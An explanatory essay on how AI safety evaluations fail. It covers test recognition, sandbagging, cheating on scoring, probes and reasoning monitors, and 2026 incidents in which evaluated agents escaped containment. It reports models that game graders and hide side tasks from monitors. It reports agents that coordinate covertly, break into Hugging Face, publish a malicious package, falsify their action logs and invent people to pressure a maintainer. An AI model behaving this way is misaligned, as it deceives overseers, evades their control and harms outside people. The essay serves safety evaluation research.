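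Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if observers start with almost no knowledge of a system's reliability and then watch it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive a further s hours is roughly t/(t + s). So after 1,000 hours without a failure, it has only about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. They concluded that other kinds of evidence, such as good development practices, experience with similar software and several independently written versions of a program, could not make up such a large shortfall.

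AI developers can collect trials much faster than aircraft makers, because millions of people may use the same model at once. A popular chatbot could accumulate 3 billion conversations. But most of that evidence arrives after release, too late to prevent the damage from a catastrophic failure, and the count of trials starts again whenever the developer changes the model.

Some researchers try to forecast rare failures rather than wait for them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful answer even if they never see that answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic calculated these probabilities for a modest number of prompts. They then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods,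 to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁸ chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. Each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. If that continued, the worst of a million prompts would have a 10% chance, even though the original tests would probably have produced no harmful answers. Jones and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, and found that the forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

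This method gives more information from a small sample than counting failures does. It still requires researchers to name the behaviour in advance, and it assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones. A new kind of attack, or a new tool for the model, would break that assumption.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

Running more trials doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built.

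A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis who needed support. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, her report on the Anthropic paper, Ryan says the company recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Scores can also change for trivial reasons, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

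Anthropic also criticises single-prompt tests, because people often extract harmful information gradually. Its example, reported by Business Standard, is a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate reply.

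A model's failure rate depends heavily on whether the test counts replies or whole conversations. A model that gives a bad reply 2% of the time will fail about 10% of five-turn conversations (1 − 0.98⁵), even if the later turns are no more dangerous than the first. If users escalate, the figure could be much higher. OpenAI's replay generates only one new reply per conversation, and OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Both companies may be right, because OpenAI was predicting average behaviour in ordinary use and Anthropic was looking for what a persistent user could obtain.

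A model can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. It may have seen the questions during training, or it may have found a shortcut that earns a passing score. A pass therefore proves the skill only if the evaluators have ruled out such explanations.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied these ideas to the evidence on loss of control. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently rated each study on three kinds of validity:

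- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the property itself. A model that appears to deceive people may only be repeating a pattern from its training data.
- **Content validity:** whether the test covers the whole property. A model that can copy its files may still be unable to pay for a server to run them on.
- **External validity:** whether the result would hold outside the test. A model that deceives people in a contrived story may not do so at work.

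They rated the evidence for six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a description of its quality and direction, not a probability. The evidence leaned the other way for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), although more generous scoring could reverse that. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and no study of any property had high external validity.

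The ratings were low mainly because the tests were artificial, so they are not evidence of safety. The systems also dated from mid-2025 or earlier. On the other hand, Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They note that high external validity may be impossible for tests of the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a model really try to escape.

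Tests for biological risk have a similar limitation, because tests on a computer do not capture the practical obstacles to making a weapon in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that existing tests provided no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. It still considered Anthropic largely justified in adopting stronger safeguards, because the tests had shown that the risk was plausible. Developers often conclude from equally incomplete evidence that their models are not too dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 essay, criticized companies for rarely explaining how they reached that conclusion when their models' test results often looked strong.

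### Existing and future models, misuse and misalignment

What evaluators can learn depends on whether the model already exists and on whether the danger comes from its users or from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart used these two distinctions to separate more manageable problems from less manageable ones.

| | Misuse by people | A misaligned system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing model** | Evaluators can assess the risk in principle, if they get more out of the model than attackers could. | Evaluators cannot assess the risk reliably, because the system may use abilities that they failed to elicit. |
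| **Future model** | Evaluators cannot forecast the risk reliably, but they can test the finished model before its release. | Evaluators cannot forecast the risk reliably, and a test after training may come too late. |

Misuse of an existing model is the most manageable problem because evaluators only have to outperform human attackers. They can use versions of the model without refusal training or train the model further on dangerous tasks. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. They might also fail to match a government with secret expertise.

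Companies have since made these tests more demanding. In November 2026, Anthropic reported on expert teams that used Claude Mythos 5.2 for difficult biological research. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams had trouble with the software around the model, so the results may understate what it can do. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold for biological weapons, but complained that nobody had said what score would have crossed it.

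Tests are therefore still limited in how well they can set an upper bound on a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Estimates of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, however, have improved since 2024.

Barnett and Thiergart also argued that evaluators cannot test for dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's replay has eased this problem a little by auditing ordinary conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The team showed in hindsight that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. But calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

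There has been less progress on testing for misalignment. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute calls such tests "still nascent" and considers finding out whether a model will misbehave a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that researchers lacked even a theoretical approach to measuring a system's inclinations. Companies now combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models, based on experience with earlier models, a review of how the current ones were trained, an alignment assessment and experiments with deliberately adversarial training. This is a stronger argument than a clean test result alone, but it is still a company's judgement about its own products.

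OpenAI's method does almost nothing to help forecast future models, because it can only predict how a model will behave in use once that model exists. To anticipate the dangerous abilities of a model that hasn't been trained yet, developers look for precursors, which are lesser abilities they expect to appear first. This can fail if a model goes from harmless to dangerous between two tests, or if the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together. Testing more often during training helps with the first problem but not the second.

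## Do AI systems behave the same way when they are tested?

The calculations so far have assumed that a model treats a test like any other task, but it may not. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is the problem of evaluation awareness. It may deliberately score below its ability, which is sandbagging. It may also cheat by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

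Recognising a test, sandbagging and cheating require different abilities and goals. To recognise a test, a model only has to detect clues that the situation is artificial. To sandbag, it also needs a goal that looking weak would serve and enough control over its answers to fail on purpose. To cheat, it has to find a flaw in the test and pursue a higher score against the testers' intent, but it doesn't have to aim to deceive anyone or plan beyond the test. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating usually makes it look more capable.

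### Recognising a test

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to show it records of conversations and ask. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 conversations from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each conversation, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. All 12 did much better than chance. Given one test and one real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest did best.

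Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately answering incorrectly, which would lower its score.

Apollo Research looks for spontaneous remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo compared an early and a late version of a model from one experimental training run. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He thinks this rise came from training the model's abilities, whereas the awareness in Anthropic's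 Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from training meant to align it. In another short run, the team filtered out the training examples that mentioned evaluation, and awareness still rose. He therefore expects it in any modern model trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and a program or another model scores each attempt.

A model's spontaneous remarks can be a poor guide to what it recognises. The UK's AI Security Institute compared an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 with two older models, and Anthropic published the results in Opus 4.6's system card, a document released with the model.

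| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The model had become better at spotting tests, but anyone who counted only its remarks about being tested would have concluded that its awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. Apollo ran its own tests on the same model and saw a high level of such remarks, so how often a model mentions testing evidently depends on the test as well as the model.

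### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. To find out whether it does, researchers can change what the model believes about its situation while holding everything else constant. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Inserting such remarks into reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness of testing therefore made o3 look better than it was, but it explained only part of the model's behaviour, since o3 still acted covertly in nearly a fifth of cases when reminded that it might be in a test.

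Other experiments have had different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. It also cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal sense of being tested and found that the size and even the direction of the effects varied from model to model. Work by Nayan and colleagues, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), offers a possible explanation. They found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and a model can have one without the other. Editing a model's written reasoning may also leave its underlying recognition of the test in place.

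A model that detects a test doesn't always behave better. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A bad result in an implausible scenario can therefore also mislead evaluators about how the model would behave in real use.

Because of this uncertainty, one developer has already had to go without a formal outside assessment of a model. In 2025, Apollo could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). It later declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6, which, as noted earlier, often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo had received one early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. In a statement agreed with Anthropic for the system card, Apollo reported no egregious misalignment in preliminary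 tests, but expected the further experiments it needed to take a long time.

### Behaviour that depends on who is asking

A model can also respond to clues that most tests leave out. In *User awareness in frontier models* (August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at the non-profit lab Transluce kept the tasks fixed and changed only the user's identity. They created 280 user profiles in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Two Claude Sonnet models then predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled borderline requests. The user's identity should not have affected any of these responses.

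When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These average effects are small, but some individuals had much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results imply nothing about the people themselves.

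The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that had not, so the study shows that such shifts exist but not how common they are. It also doesn't show that Claude thought it was being tested, since the judge that read its reasoning found remarks about evaluation in only 1.5% of trials. Evaluators usually invent the people and companies in their scenarios, so they would miss anything a model does only for real and powerful ones. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

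### Sandbagging

A model can score low because it refuses tasks or because evaluators elicit its abilities poorly, as in the earlier cyber example. To show that it held back, evaluators have to rule out both causes and find evidence that it could have done better, such as a higher score on the same tasks once it has no reason to fail.

The UK's AI Security Institute staged a contest to test how well people can detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team of three or four people prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed on certain tests. A blue team of the same size had to identify those models without knowing how the red team had trained them. To win outright, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any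 of the others was, and a referee had to find its evidence clear enough. The blue team could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the others, although the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* lists ten methods from the trial.

One method did restore the hidden abilities. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task, the model consistently performed at its full level. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. But an evaluator checking whether a model can help make a weapon needs to measure its real ability, and can do so without knowing why the first score was low. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers train models on the kind of task they are testing before they trust a low score.

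The method requires a correct demonstration, which evaluators may not have for a task that human experts can't do, and permission to train the model. The contest also provides little evidence of how often sandbagging happens, because the red team deliberately built the models to sandbag.

Anthropic had an AI model read 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, and researchers then checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. They also looked for tasks on which the model got worse as training went on, which might mean it had learned to hold back. Eight of about 200 tasks fitted that pattern. Anthropic could explain six of them, mostly by refusals or quirks of the test. The other two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and after a brief investigation Anthropic attributed the drop to harmless variation. It conceded that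 sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily escape checks like these if the model never wrote about it, but thought a current model was unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing about it.

### Cheating on the scoring

Cheating is easier to prove, because evaluators can often find the exploit in the record of what the model did. The testing organisation METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated in both ways so often that METR could not produce a usable result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

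METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the attempts in which the model cheated, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
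| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown. Leaving it out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR to someone who would begin to doubt their bathroom scale because it shows 130 pounds when they are barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

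METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An outside evaluator whose own test has failed may therefore have to rely on the developer's figures. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

A high rate of cheating is partly due to the design of the test. METR believes that the wording of a task and its instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Guarding the answers better would also reduce cheating. But models have begun to look for how they will be scored. Hobbhahn describes the model from the experimental training run regularly searching its files for the program that would grade it. An agent with wider access may go beyond its own files. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke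 into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misconduct, and had told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because it might have learned to avoid detection. That reasoning is sensible, but it means that a developer could get the same clean report whether it had fixed the model or failed to.

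### How much is a clean result worth?

In July 2026 Alexa Pan argued that the value of an alignment evaluation depends on its detection rate. Suppose that before testing there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the evaluation never raises a false alarm. Let d be the detection rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is misaligned after a clean result is

0.05 × (1 − d) / [0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95]

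If the evaluation catches half of misaligned models, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned falls from 5% to 2.6%. If it catches nine in ten, the chance falls to 0.5%. If all misaligned models can recognise the evaluation and behave well during it, it catches none and the chance stays at 5%, however many tests the evaluators run.

Repeating the test helps only when the misses are independent. If two independent evaluations each catch half of misaligned models, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned falls from 2.6% after the first to about 1.3% after the second. If misaligned models can recognize both evaluations from the same clue, the second catches no more of them and the chance stays at 2.6%.

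An average detection rate can also hide how poorly an evaluation detects the models that matter most. To use invented figures again, suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance that the model is misaligned but clumsy and a 1% chance that it is misaligned and good at hiding it. The evaluation catches 95% of the first kind and 10% of the second, or 78% overall. After a clean result, the total chance of misalignment falls from 5% to about 1.1%, but nearly all of that drop is in the clumsy kind. The chance that the model is a skilled deceiver falls only from 1% to 0.94%.

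In its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. According to METR's review (2026), one claim in this argument is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals, and the next is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from an assessment like this. The second claim, which amounts to saying that d is high, is the reason to treat the first as evidence that the model lacks such goals.

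Pan partly agrees with Anthropic's conclusion. The example shows how someone can agree and still doubt the tests. A person who starts with a 5% chance that the model is misaligned already thinks it probably isn't, perhaps because of how the developer trained it or how limited its abilities are. The disagreement is then about how much the evaluation adds to that confidence. This disagreement matters more as models improve, because it becomes harder to argue that a model couldn't hide misaligned goals if it had them.

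Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned frontier models to measure d on. Researchers can build artificial ones, as the red team did for the sandbagging contest, and count how many the evaluators catch. That is probably the best evidence available, but it applies to naturally misaligned models only if they would misbehave in similar ways.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently because a test looks artificial, evaluators can try to make it look real, but this has become slow. Hobbhahn says that building a test now includes persuading the model that it isn't being tested, and that accurate details can make this harder because models hold false beliefs. When Apollo built a scenario about the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, the model being tested didn't believe that a model called o4 or o5 existed. Apollo had to change the whole set-up until the model found it plausible.

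Measures such as EvalDetectBench can at least show developers which of their tests are easy for models to spot. In the study, three of the strongest models gave a set of benchmarks an average score above 0.83, where 1 means that every question marked the conversation as a test.

Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, avoids most of the invented detail, but traces of the original model remain, so a replayed conversation isn't quite the same as one the new model would have had itself. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and that having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference.

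Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Steinhardt objected that having people review random samples of real use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Samples from real use give the best evidence about common behaviour, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how it would behave in situations that haven't arisen yet, and has to invent those situations.

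### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers use white-box methods to examine what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to find patterns in them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones at least moderately well in all six models studied. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's analysis of its Claude Mythos Preview found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model stated it.

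Researchers can also alter the model's activations, a technique called steering, to weaken its recognition that it is being tested and see how it behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes the clearest demonstration, by Hua and colleagues. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew in advance what behaviour successful steering should produce. Steering did make the model behave during a test as it did with real users.

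Nobody knows how a real model would behave if it didn't recognise that it was being tested. To investigate this, Anthropic recorded Opus 4.6's activations on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation. It derived four patterns from the differences and suppressed each while running its usual alignment tests. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly helping users with harmful requests. The rate was then higher than that of Opus 4.5 with no pattern suppressed, but lower than that of Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

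That result is encouraging about the worst behaviours, but it can be read in more than one way. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test scores indicate. Or, as Anthropic suggests, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, so suppressing that thought would impair a skill it also uses with real users. Anthropic could not make the steering much stronger because the model's output began to become garbled. Outsiders with ordinary access cannot repeat the experiment. Apollo Research wants companies to give external evaluators the same steering tools that the companies use, and it would benefit from this change as an evaluator.

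### Reading a model's written reasoning

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, and it has revealed much of what this section describes, including the rise in awareness during OpenAI's experimental run. But it is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One way it could fail to do so is if the model hides information in its choice of words. To check for this, Anthropic trained one copy of Opus 4.6's underlying model on the original reasoning from 11,000 maths transcripts and another on paraphrases, which would have destroyed most hidden content. The two copies did about equally well, so most of what the reasoning contributed was in its ordinary meaning, at least for maths.

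A model can also leave things out of its reasoning. In one test, Anthropic instructed models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in 46% of attempts when it had a private space for planning, and in 18% when the monitor could read its reasoning, which was still more than earlier models.

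Transluce found a similar decline without asking models to hide anything. When the user appeared to be Askell, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising her in 30% of its reasoning traces. The later Opus 4.7 did so in under 2%, but still changed its behaviour. The trend isn't universal, since Google's recent Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned recognising her in 63%.

Developers can make this worse by accident. If they penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. Hobbhahn likewise worries that any remedy for evaluation awareness might make it less visible without making it less common.

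### Assessing the training run

Evaluators could also examine how a model developed during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model secretly pursuing its own goals can pass tests of the finished version only if it chooses well when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier version might have chosen less well, or its reasoning might have been easier to understand. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, and that such goals might also emerge without being detectable at any stage.

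It proposes three levels of access. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model to see whether a worrying tendency appears and later stops being visible. They could inspect the training data and scoring to find out whether the developer had been rewarding that tendency. They could also review the developer's record of what it changed and why, which could reveal a problem that the first two might miss. If a developer responds to every alarming piece of reasoning by adding examples of nicer reasoning, each fix may be reasonable, but after enough rounds the developer has in effect trained the model to look good to its monitors.

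Developers already do some of this themselves, as Anthropic did when it compared Opus 4.6's scores at different points in training. Outsiders have yet to show that they can catch hidden goals this way. Apollo, which intends to offer the service, says an assessment could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release. The harder obstacle is that training methods are among a company's most valuable secrets. Companies have little reason to share them until evaluators have a proven method, and evaluators can't develop one without seeing real training runs. Apollo suggests starting with old runs, or with the short stretch of training between two versions that behave differently.

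## Can testing itself cause a loss of control?

A test can give a misleading result, and it can also do harm while it is running. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

### Realism and containment

To find out how much damage a model could do, evaluators turn off the filters that would stop it, give it realistic tools and targets, and let it keep trying. Each choice makes the result more informative but also makes an escape more harmful, because an escaped agent would be capable and persistent and lack its usual safeguards. Evaluators also have to build the containment before they know how strong the model is, since that is what they are testing.

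OpenAI's experience shows that drawing out an agent's full ability is closely linked to the risk of escape. To measure that ability, OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox, the closed environment where it ran.

The risk of an escape also grows with the number of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is no higher than that. But if the rate is exactly that, 30,000 runs have about a 95% chance of producing at least one escape (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). Evaluators therefore can't establish that containment is this reliable just by running dangerous tests inside it. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but OpenAI's agents told one another what they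 had found.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet but let them fetch software through a shared internal package store. Agents used the store to leave one another messages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that gave them a way to reach the internet. Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

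OpenAI had several warnings. According to its August technical report, agents in training runs had reached the internet through the store by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked the store offline, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

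Agents were on the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on its production systems and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after its agents had got back online. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and stopped the evaluation. Of the four steps described earlier, measurement had worked at least twice before the break-in, but interpretation had failed because the leaders responsible for incident response did not see why it mattered that agents were communicating with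 one another.

OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not give them the hidden data that would prove success. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce that data anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the data they already had.

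OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues' account, that the agents were trying to outwit the scorer, seems better supported, since many agents had already concluded that no solution existed. Guarding the answers better would stop agents looking for them, but it would do little about agents trying to outwit a scorer on a task they can't complete. Removing the impossible tasks would probably do more to prevent a repeat. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

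The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. At least a fifth of those studied showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it as experiments. An escape can therefore make the test's results unreliable as well as cause harm outside the test.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the transcripts. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgement calls.

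### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target in an environment built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

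The first of these break-ins happened in April, and neither company noticed until Anthropic's review on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. A fourth case took about seven months to find. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January, but the first review missed the batch of transcripts that showed it. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR.

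Here models mistook the real world for a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will recognise one. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw showed the year as 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems.

Models also differed in how they acted when they realised a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 realised this in all four of its runs and kept attacking, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic hopes that more advanced models respond more appropriately, but cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

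### Internet access by design

AISI was comparing two practice networks by testing seven models over 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

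In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the test. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

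A closed network would have prevented all of this, but then AISI would not have learned that the model might deceive strangers to complete a task.

### Pauses and repairs

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It soon restarted its in-house tests but kept external tests of unreleased models on hold for several weeks, and announced on 31 August that they had resumed, Reuters reported. It also paused some of the riskier reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

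OpenAI had halted all work on the experimental model and its derivatives by 25 July, apart from one overlooked version that it shut down on 29 July. In August it disclosed that it had paused AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Many jobs involving its next model, Astra, stayed on hold for longer while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety work. Starting there makes sense, because a developer that keeps training while its evaluations are paused knows less and less about what it is building.

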